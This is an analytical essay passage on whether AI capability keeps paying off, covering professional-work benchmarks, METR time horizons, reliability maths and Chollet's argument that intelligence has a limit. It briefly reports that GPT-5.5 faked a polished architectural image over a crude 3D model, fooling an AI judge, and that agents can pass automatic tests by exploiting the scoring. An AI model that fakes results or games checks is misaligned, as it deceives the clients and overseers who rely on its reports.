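Whether partial credit is the right measure depends on how the buyer will use the result. Suppose a job would take a person 10 hours. If a model's draft takes one hour to check and five to repair, it saves four hours, though an all-or-nothing test would score it zero. A rubric might give 65% to another draft that takes an hour to check and turns out to be useless, which wastes that hour. If the model is reliable enough that nobody needs to check its work, the buyer saves all 10 hours.

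Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who leads security and policy research at the data company Scale AI, makes a similar distinction between helping a worker and replacing one. Sehwag told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, that an agent's help might cut a 30-minute task to 10 minutes, but that agents could not reliably complete whole tasks alone. A better model can bring steady gains to people who repair its drafts, but a firm that wants to hand over the whole job may see no gain until the model passes the required threshold.

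Hong and colleagues suggest that this threshold helps explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores would imply, and they expect much more impact as models cross it on more tasks. The explanation is plausible, but their test can't separate it from slow adoption. Wan and colleagues found that people make little use of Claude for most of the tasks where it could save time, which suggests that adoption would lag even if the models were good enough.

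### Four tests of professional work

Larger tests that cover many more occupations than Epoch AI's include OpenAI's GDPval, the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, Agents' Last Exam, and GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026.

| Test | Tasks | How the designers chose the work | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPval | At least 30 for each of 44 occupations | Large sectors of the US economy, then the occupations with the highest total pay | Parity with experts: GPT-5.2 (by February 2026) |
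| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects | Real commissions from freelance platforms | 15.8%: Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long professional tasks for AI agents | Broad coverage of the economy | 52.7%: GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
| GDPx | 206 | Domains where SemiAnalysis expects frontier models to matter most | 19.3%: GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) |

AI performs level with experts on one test but scores below 20% on another. The scores come from different months and models, but dates alone can't explain the gap. The tests also differ in how hard the tasks are and what counts as success.

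In GDPval, professionals create tasks from their own work, and expert graders compare a model's result with a human expert's. Wan and colleagues estimate, with low to medium confidence, that writing and checking the tasks cost at least $500,000. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts soon after the test came out, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Ho attributes this gap to the need to run benchmarks quickly and often, which pushes designers towards clean, self-contained tasks. Much of the difficulty of Ho's own work came instead from handling several programs or picking up an organisation's style.

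GDPval's comparisons also depend partly on the graders' taste. According to the economics podcast Justified Posteriors, human graders agreed on which piece of work was better only 70% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. Among the tasks that the AI lost, 2.7% involved a catastrophic error, such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. In a win rate, such an error counts the same as a loss for a slightly dull presentation, but an employer might refuse to use a model that makes such errors. One of the podcast's hosts also argues that much knowledge work is social coordination, which a test of written reports and presentations leaves out.

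The RLI uses larger projects, including architecture, animation, jewellery design and game development. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project and an average of 28.9, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good. For example, Sehwag told Dunham that no client will pay for a window design with the wrong dimensions, however attractive it looks.

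When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Other attempts produced corrupt or empty files, or left out parts of the instructions. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the Manus agent would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 on offer, or 1.2%. The six projects it completed were worth about $290 on average, compared with $600 for all 240, so counting finished jobs roughly doubled its apparent economic value.

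By June 2026 the record was 4.17%. "After six months we are still seeing less than 5%," Sehwag told Dunham. Less than a month later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. These results contradicted any conclusion from the first months of results that returns were flat.

The jump came partly from better models and partly from a better setup. The new agents worked in a full desktop environment with more than 30 professional applications, and each had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client, checking the work and returning it for changes until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is better evidence about the models because both had this setup. However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project,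 compared with $50 for Opus 4.8, to allow for its higher prices.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It calibrated the judge on earlier models, whose automation rate was about 3%, and then used it to grade two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the rates from human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice, and AI agents are still poor at operating such software. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order (a rank correlation of 0.90), so it was useful for comparing them but not for estimating how often a client would accept their work.

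In the RLI, models did no worse on projects that took people longer, although longer coding tasks tend to be harder for AI. Current models may be unable to transcribe music that a skilled professional could transcribe quickly, but they may take only minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours.

### Why GDPx leaves out most of the economy

GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI), hardware design, materials science, AI alignment and software engineering. It leaves out industries such as government and real estate by design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) criticises GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a government classification of occupations. The paper argues that AI's impact is very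 unevenly spread, and that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. A test meant to track frontier models should therefore focus on the work where those models make the most difference.

This is reasonable for comparing frontier models, but it makes GDPx a poor guide to the average return to capability. If an economy had 100 tasks, and an older model could finish 80 of them and a newer one 84, a representative test would show a rise from 80% to 84%. A test built only from the 20 tasks that the older model failed would show a rise from 0% to 20%. Both results would be correct, but the upgrade would seem to matter little on the first test and enormously on the second.

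Neither result measures the value of the upgrade. If each task were worth the same, the newer model would add 5% to the total value of the work AI could do. If each of the 20 hard tasks were worth ten times as much as an easy one, the total would rise from 80 units to 120, a gain of 50%. SemiAnalysis expects something like the second case. It may well be right about chip design or drug research, but we can't confirm that from the percentage of tasks completed without knowing what each task is worth.

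The reasoning behind GDPx also supports part of the case for flat returns. If most tasks can't justify the price of the best model, most buyers have little to gain from an upgrade. The same upgrade can be nearly worthless for household questions but valuable for materials science. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly found from experience that Fable 5.2 was not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but was worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. On GDPx, Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 12%, and Fable 5.2 then scored 16.4%, over a third more.

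SemiAnalysis presents the difficulty of GDPx as an advantage, because low scores leave room to measure future models. That difficulty also means that GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 19.3% is not an estimate of how much professional work it can do. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the benchmark's simulated nine-hour workdays, more than four times its GDPx score. Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The gap between models was no smaller despite the higher completion rate, unlike on a saturated benchmark, where high scores are close together.

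GDPx scores also depend on how SemiAnalysis treats refusals. Some models have safety classifiers, programs that block requests flagged as dangerous, and these sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology or alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those three domains. It also gives partial credit, because law and finance are so hard that the usual all-or-nothing marking separates the models poorly. They think one could defend either ranking as the correct one. The choice depends on whether one wants to measure completion or capability. A biologist whose request is blocked gets no work done, so for that buyer a refusal is a failure. Someone who wants to know how intelligent the model is should leave the blocked tasks out.

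### How well general scores predict finished work

Models with higher general scores also tend to complete more work. In October, Opus 5.5 shared the highest ECI score, 169, according to Mantell and Stewart, and it later led GDPx at launch. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since overtaken it on both measures. The two newer models score about the same on the ECI, but Astra leads Fable by 2.9 percentage points on GDPx. That gap is about six of the 206 tasks if all count equally, which is small enough to be partly luck.

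The level of success is much harder to predict. Someone who knew only that Fable 5.2 had an ECI score of 174 could not have predicted that it would complete about 70% of ORGWorld's simulated workdays, score 16% on GDPx and fall short of the standard for an employee at Epoch AI. The ECI formula can turn a general score into an expected result on a particular test, but only after other models' results on that test have been used to estimate its difficulty, and most employers have no such results for their own work.

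Tests that resemble the work could fill part of this gap. In the EconEvals study, Wan and colleagues had a language model play workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and write realistic requests for an AI assistant. Another model judged the answers. The scores had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations, where 1 would mean an identical order. In most comparisons, the new tests predicted GDPval scores as well as or better than generic benchmarks did, though only seven of nine results were statistically significant.

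The advantage is useful, especially as the requests cost less than $1,000 to produce. But a correlation of 0.67 leaves much of the ranking unexplained, and the study covered only ten models, mostly cheaper ones from before the 2026 frontier. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that GDPval's tasks are better because they require finished products, such as a legal brief, while an EconEvals request might cover only the legal research. EconEvals therefore predicts how models will rank on another test, which was itself too easy to reveal the failures that Epoch AI and the RLI found.

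Rankings can also change from one kind of work to another. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the leading models of July 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol led Agents' Last Exam with 52.7%, 12.2 points ahead of the best model from any other company. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of making changes to large software projects, Claude Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Sol 64.6%. A single score for "professional work" would hide this difference, as a general score does.

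Kaliaperumal's most striking comparison is between a cheap model and an expensive one. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Luna, the budget model of its family, eleven weeks after its previous flagship, GPT-5.5. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of GPT-5.5's prices. OpenAI's own tables had results for both models on 23 benchmarks:

| Benchmarks | Luna ahead | GPT-5.5 ahead |
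| --- | --- | --- |
| Agentic and professional work | 7 | 3 |
| Everything else | 2 | 11 |
| All | 9 | 14 |

Counting all 23 equally makes GPT-5.5 the better model, but someone buying a model for office work would probably have done better with Luna and saved money. Luna trailed mainly on academic knowledge, competition mathematics, understanding images and recalling details from long texts. A general score that weighted these subjects heavily would have led that buyer towards the more expensive model.

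The comparison has weaknesses. Kaliaperumal decided which benchmarks counted as professional work, and the group includes GraphWalks, a test of tracing connections through a long list, which few people do professionally. Counting wins also ignores their size, and the results come from the company that sells both models. Still, the case shows that a model's price and its general score can both be poor guides to what it will finish. It doesn't show that capability had stopped mattering, since Luna was a newer model and better at much of the work.

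Weaknesses that seem academic can still matter in some jobs. Kaliaperumal reports that Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5% on a test of recalling details from very long conversations. A company that wants short customer emails answered can ignore that difference, but a law firm searching thousands of pages for one promise made years earlier would have good reason to pay for the older GPT-5.5.

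## How small gains in reliability lengthen the tasks a model can finish

For a model, meeting 20 requirements in one report is much like getting 20 steps in a row right. AI agents often take hundreds of steps on a job as they open files, change code, run the program, read the error message and try again. Over that many steps, even a tiny chance of error at each one can make most attempts fail, so reducing it slightly can let many more succeed. This is the main mathematical argument that improving models can keep making them more useful even after their benchmark scores flatten.

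### The length formula

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that any mistake spoils the whole task. The model completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. To find the longest task that it finishes at a success rate s, set p^n equal to s and take logarithms:

n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished at 50% success | At 80% success | At 99% success |
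| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step reliability from 99% to 99.5% doubles the length of the tasks a model can finish. When the per-step success rate p is close to 1, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so the number of steps a model can complete with 50% success is about 0.693 divided by the per-step error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length, whatever overall success rate the user requires.

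A benchmark of short questions would barely show the difference. On 1,000 one-step questions, the 99% model would get about 990 right and the 99.5% model about 995. Luck typically moves the 99% model's score by about three questions in either direction, so one run might not rank the two models correctly.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to show how progress across a series of models could seem to stall. Suppose the first model can finish a single step 50% of the time, and each new model doubles the length of task it can finish at that same success rate. Accuracy per step then rises from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92%, 96%, 98%, 99% and 99.5%, so the gain from each doubling shrinks from 21 percentage points to about half a point.

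The same approximation helps explain how linear growth on the ECI can accompany exponential growth in task length. Equal gains on the ECI multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor. Near p = 1, those odds are roughly 1 divided by the error rate, and task length is roughly proportional to them. If each step behaved like a question on a benchmark with a slope of 0.139, a gain of five ECI points would double task length, as it did when Epoch AI launched the index.

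Requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the tasks a model can finish about 69 times shorter. A model that makes an error in one of every 1,000 steps finishes 693-step tasks half the time, but it reaches 99% success only on tasks of up to ten steps. To finish 693-step tasks 99% of the time, it would have to cut its error rate to about one in 69,000 steps.

### Testing execution without planning

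In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, each model was given the full list of words and their numbers, then the next word at every turn. It only had to look up each number and add it to the total, which took no planning or outside knowledge. An earlier paper had cited models' failures on longer versions of puzzles as evidence that they could not reason. Sinha and colleagues thought the models had the right plan but made mistakes while carrying it out.

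The results support them, at least for this task. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open-weight models in the main test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Its accuracy must have dropped as the task went on, which violates one of the formula's assumptions.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The more wrong answers they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way tends to follow a record full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with over 200 billion parameters performed well with long,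 correct records, but their accuracy still fell when the record contained errors.

Reasoning fixed the problem in Qwen3 models. When they wrote out intermediate steps, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because they worked out each turn without referring to old answers. Deleting older turns also helped models that did not reason, but this only works when the task does not depend on those turns.

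Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If error rates were constant, these lengths would correspond to accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81% per step. The models are now more than a year old, so their scores are out of date, but the gaps between them still show how small differences in accuracy per step can produce large differences in the length of task a model can finish.

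A calculator can easily do the addition in this task, and real jobs allow many more actions and several correct plans. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. In published records of failed agent runs, they judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They admit that whether a given step in such a run was correct is often a matter of opinion.

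### METR's time horizons

Real tasks don't come with a count of steps, so METR measures their length by how long they take a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times. (For times of one hour and four hours, this gives two hours.) Each AI model then makes about six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results:

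ln(chance of success / chance of failure) = a − b × log2(human time)

The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures how difficult the work is, not how long the model runs, since agents usually finish several times faster than people. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. Raising the odds of success from 1:1 to 4:1 therefore requires halving the task length three times, so b is ln(4) / 3, or 0.46. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds by about 0.63, so these models would have a 39% chance of finishing a 24-hour task.

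METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had grown exponentially, doubling about every 196 days over the whole period it had measured. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes how a forecast made that month soon looked too low. Cotra had predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The record was then about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record holder, reached about 12.

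In November, METR published a version of the measure that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes this version. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That rate is a tenfold increase every year.

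The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. Opus 4.6's estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the older task set contained few very long tasks, and that METR often had to guess how long those would take people. When a model solves nearly every task, METR also has few failures from which to estimate its limit. Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR marked all measurements above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

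Estimated horizons also depend on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

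### Failures are not independent

If every hour of work carried the same risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon (ln(0.5) / ln(0.8)). Metavert puts the actual ratio at four to ten. The simplest explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

A model might have an error rate of 0.1% per step on familiar tasks and 3% per step on awkward ones. If half its tasks are of each kind, its average success rate is 80% at about 16 steps and 50% at about 83, roughly five times as many. Short tasks fail more often than the simple formula predicts because some of them are awkward, and long tasks fail less often than it predicts because some of them are familiar.

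This also means a model can become far more reliable at what it already does well without its time horizon growing much. Halving both error rates would still double the 50% length, from 83 steps to 166, but halving only the error rate on the familiar tasks would raise it to just 99.

Repeated attempts at the same task show this dependence. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses METR's data on 26 models and 228 tasks. All of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes people.

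Majority voting is another way to test whether a model's errors are independent. If a model had an independent 1% chance of error on each attempt at a step, the majority answer from three attempts would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the model could finish tasks more than 30 times as long. When Sinha and colleagues tried majority voting with Gemma3 12B, it helped only slightly, apparently because the model made many of the same mistakes each time.

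When failures are dependent, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours may nearly always succeed at some two-hour jobs and nearly always fail at others. A firm that does the same kind of job every week can find out whether the model nearly always succeeds at it. If so, the firm can rely on the model for jobs far longer than those in the table's 99% column. But trying again rarely helps with a job that the model always fails.

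Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 were almost equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, the relationship between human time and difficulty is roughly steady, but they see no reason why it should continue for tasks longer than those in METR's older set.

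Outside METR's tests, the kind of work can matter as much as its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how agents perform on the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model.

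Naam (2026) uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. For 1 September, Naam derives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models, and calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons would then be about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

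The comparison is weaker than those ratios suggest. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from ECI scores, not measured by METR. The 80% standard is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing password or an impossible request, an objection Naam discusses. If one task in five were impossible, no model could have an 80% horizon. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would then be more than half an hour, so a figure of 12 minutes indicates that many short tasks fail for reasons unrelated to length. Naam is still right that a week-long horizon on METR's tasks doesn't mean a firm can hand over a week of its ordinary work.

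METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so their completion times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of someone who knows the project. In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Catching mistakes and paying for checks

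The formula assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but an agent that writes faulty code can run it, see the error message and fix it. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage. This cuts its effective error rate to 0.1% and raises the task length it can finish at 50% success from 69 steps to 693. Better checking can therefore lengthen the tasks a model can finish even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

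Asking models to check their work doesn't necessarily make them good at it. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their running total at every turn. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows and their accuracy then collapsed faster. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking for old ones. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as sending an email to the wrong customer.

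Much work outside software lacks the external signals that tell an agent when something has gone wrong. One of METR's new tasks asked models to design evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. An agent that picks a poor research question gets no error message, and it may carry out the next 500 steps perfectly without producing anything useful. GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment for Epoch AI failed in this way because of a badly chosen token budget.

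Automatic checks can also pass bad work. Metavert reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had counted as successes. An agent can satisfy a test without doing what its designer wanted, so some of the apparent gain in task length may come from exploiting the scoring.

When a person has to check an agent's work, the checking can take longer than doing the work. Suppose a job would take an expert eight hours, and an agent completes it half the time and otherwise produces nothing usable. Before counting the time spent checking, the agent saves an average of four hours per attempt, so the expert loses time if each check takes more than four hours. Checking the total of a long column of figures may mean adding it up again, whereas a computer can check a formal mathematical proof in moments.

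### Is a longer task worth more?

Sinha and colleagues link task length to economic value because employers often pay people for their time. If a week of an expert's work costs 40 times as much as an hour, a model that can do the week's work seems far more valuable than one that can do only an hour's.

How much a longer horizon helps depends on whether the work can be split up. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them separately. 1,000 copies of a model with a one-hour horizon could do the same, so a longer horizon adds little for this kind of work.

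Many other jobs can be split with some extra work. A person might divide a 40-hour job into pieces short enough for the model and spend 15 minutes on each to check it and set up the next. This takes ten hours with one-hour pieces, five with two-hour pieces, two and a half with four-hour pieces, and an hour and a quarter with eight-hour pieces. Each doubling of task length saves half as much time as the one before, so exponential growth in the horizon brings diminishing returns.

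Returns look very different for a job that can't be split, such as finding a fault in a complex system where each repair exposes another problem. A user may get nothing from a model that regularly starts to fail after 20 hours, and the full benefit from one that lasts for 40. Short decisions can also be worth more than long tasks. An experienced researcher may take ten minutes to choose which experiment to run, and that choice may determine the value of the next month's work. A model's time horizon is weak evidence of whether it would choose well.

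## The argument that intelligence has an upper limit

Choosing the right experiment is closer to what many people mean by intelligence than getting 500 steps right in a row. Some researchers think that this kind of ability can't rise much beyond what capable people already have. In March 2026, François Chollet, the designer of the ARC-AGI tests, posted a short argument for this view, which the economics writer Noah Smith quotes in the newsletter Noahpinion. It has four premises:

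1. Intelligence is a conversion ratio: how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills.
2. A ratio of this kind has a best possible value.
3. Smart people haven't quite reached that value, but they are close enough that further gains would be marginal.
4. Machines will also have more speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but people can get most of this from external tools.

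Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. If all four premises are true, even a perfectly intelligent machine would do little that a smart person with good tools couldn't.

### A ratio and its best value

A ratio, such as the amount learned per example, can have a maximum even if the total has none. An engine can't turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into motion, but a ship's engine does far more work than a motorcycle's because it burns more fuel. Similarly, a model that learns no more from each example than a person does could still learn from a million times as many examples. A limit on the ratio therefore limits only one source of capability.

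The best possible value also depends on the problems. Chollet had made a related argument in a 2017 essay, which cited the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible problems, no method does better than random guessing. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) answers that this average gives patternless worlds as much weight as orderly ones like ours. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, illustrates the point with ways of predicting coin flips. One always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, gives heads a probability of (M + 1) / (M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. A person can also notice patterns in the order of the flips. If each predictor bets on the side it thinks likelier, its long-run success rate depends on the sequence:

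| Sequence | Fixed 73% rule | Laplace's rule | Person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 73% heads | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Random, 7% heads | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| Heads, tails, tails, repeated | 33% | 67% | 100% |

Replacing Laplace's rule with a person gains 33 percentage points on the repeating sequence but nothing on the random coins, where the rule eventually does as well as any predictor can. MIRI also describes an ideal predictor, Solomonoff induction, which considers every pattern a computer program could generate and gives more weight to shorter programs. No real computer could run it. It supports Chollet's claim that an optimum exists, but it doesn't show how far people are from that optimum.

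### How close people are to the limit

Chollet's posts don't measure that distance. Smith, who had suggested a similar limit a year earlier, observes informally that the mathematician Terence Tao sounds superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but like a fairly smart ordinary man when he talks about where to have lunch. Perhaps nobody can be much better than an ordinary person at choosing lunch. But in mathematics it was clearly possible to do better than the best people. Smith reports that an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, and that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution.

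Results on Chollet's own test, ARC-AGI-3, also count against the premise. With the better harness, GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions per level as the median person, which is more than a marginal improvement, though Chollet was writing about smart people, not median ones, and the count leaves out everything that Astra learned in training.

In 2017 Chollet gave a different reason to expect little from greater intelligence. He argued that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't. MIRI replies that the smartest chimpanzees' failure to build rockets doesn't show that people can't reach the Moon. All people have nearly the same brain design. If a new mental mechanism needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten, so evolution could hardly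 have built it in a few geniuses alone. The difference between an average person and Einstein is therefore a poor guide to what a different design could do.

MIRI's main example of a different design is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and played far better than any person. But it learned by playing against itself in many more games than a person could play in a lifetime, so it may have learned less from each game than a human player does. If so, it isn't evidence against a limit on the conversion ratio, but it shows that a machine can far surpass people without a better ratio.

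MIRI asks why general reasoning should be any different from Go. One possible reason is that Go has exact rules and allows fast practice, whereas nobody can run a million drug trials in three days. That would make progress slower in medicine than in Go, but it wouldn't show that people are near the limit of intelligence. A limit can exist and still be very high, as in MIRI's example of a supernova, which is extremely hot but not infinitely hot.

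### Whether tools can make up the difference

In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell agrees with Chollet that people learn very efficiently from few examples, but considers the claim about tools the weakest part of the argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner can think about only around seven at once. Checking every possible group of seven, about 1.5 quadrillion in all, would take 47 million years at one per second, and could still miss a pattern that involved more than seven variables. Towell gives the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which depend on many interacting parts. Scientists had worked on this problem for decades, with supercomputers, before AlphaFold solved it.

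In principle, a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any calculation that a computer can, so the obstacle is time. AlphaFold is also an external tool that people built, so Chollet could count it as an example of his premise. But if AI systems count as tools, the premise gives buyers no reason to avoid better ones, because they still want to know how valuable a better tool would be. If AI systems don't count, AlphaFold shows that the other tools weren't enough.

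People can also try to make up for their limits by working together. MIRI describes a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. MIRI attributes the group's loss to the slow exchange of ideas through speech. One game is weak evidence, but in this case a large group failed to match one better player.

Speed of thought is even harder to get from a tool. MIRI guesses that computers a thousand times faster would speed up AI research at most fivefold, while researchers who thought a thousand times faster might speed it up fiftyfold. If these guesses are roughly right, faster thinking could help researchers much more than faster computers would.

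### A theorem about a fixed set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, proves that returns must shrink under certain conditions, without relying on Chollet's definition of intelligence. Majumdar gives every possible task a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1. The utility of the nth system in a series, U(n), is the total weight of the tasks it can solve. The gain from the next system is

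Δ(n) = U(n + 1) − U(n)

The theorem assumes that the tasks and their weights never change, and that each system can still solve everything its predecessor could. U(n) then never falls and never exceeds 1. Future gains can't add up to more than 1 − U(n), so the individual gains must approach zero.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't establish when the gains become small. At most 100 upgrades can each add at least one percentage point, but they could come at any time. Ten nearly worthless upgrades could come before one that adds 30 points, as in the example of the firm and the chip. The theorem also doesn't account for what each upgrade costs.

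It also measures the share of tasks solved, which can grow at a different rate from their total value. Suppose there are 1,600 tasks, and each upgrade solves half of those that remain. The first 800 are worth $100 each. The table shows the gain from each upgrade if the value per newly solved task stays the same, doubles with each upgrade, or triples with each upgrade.

| Upgrade | New tasks solved | Gain if value stays the same | Gain if value doubles | Gain if value triples |
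| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 800 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 400 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $120,000 |
| 3 | 200 | $20,000 | $80,000 | $180,000 |
| 4 | 100 | $10,000 | $80,000 | $270,000 |

The share of newly solved tasks halves each time, consistent with the theorem, but the gain in value can shrink, stay level or grow. With a fixed list of tasks, that gain can't stay level or grow forever. If the tasks' total value is finite, Majumdar's proof would still apply with each task weighted by its share of that value. Higher values for harder tasks can delay the decline for a long time, but only new tasks or values that rise over time can prevent it.

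If people keep finding new work for better models, the theorem no longer applies. For example, if each new model solves 80% of all tasks but the number of tasks doubles between models, the measured gain is zero, although each model solves twice as many tasks as the last. Majumdar leaves changing task environments to future work.

Chollet himself has rejected the idea of a fixed set of tasks. In *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he told Patel that the space of possible tasks is infinite and that the world changes every day. He argued that if the world were stable and predictable enough, evolution would have given us fixed behaviour and we wouldn't need intelligence.

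For prediction tasks, Majumdar also shows that the possible gain is at most twice the weight that the theory gives to all hypotheses too complex for the current system. However, this bound applies to expected losses, calculated as if the predictor's own forecasts were right. A forecaster who is 99% sure of heads expects to be wrong 1% of the time, even if the coin always lands on tails. So the bound doesn't limit how many actual mistakes a better predictor could avoid.

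### What human ability and earnings suggest

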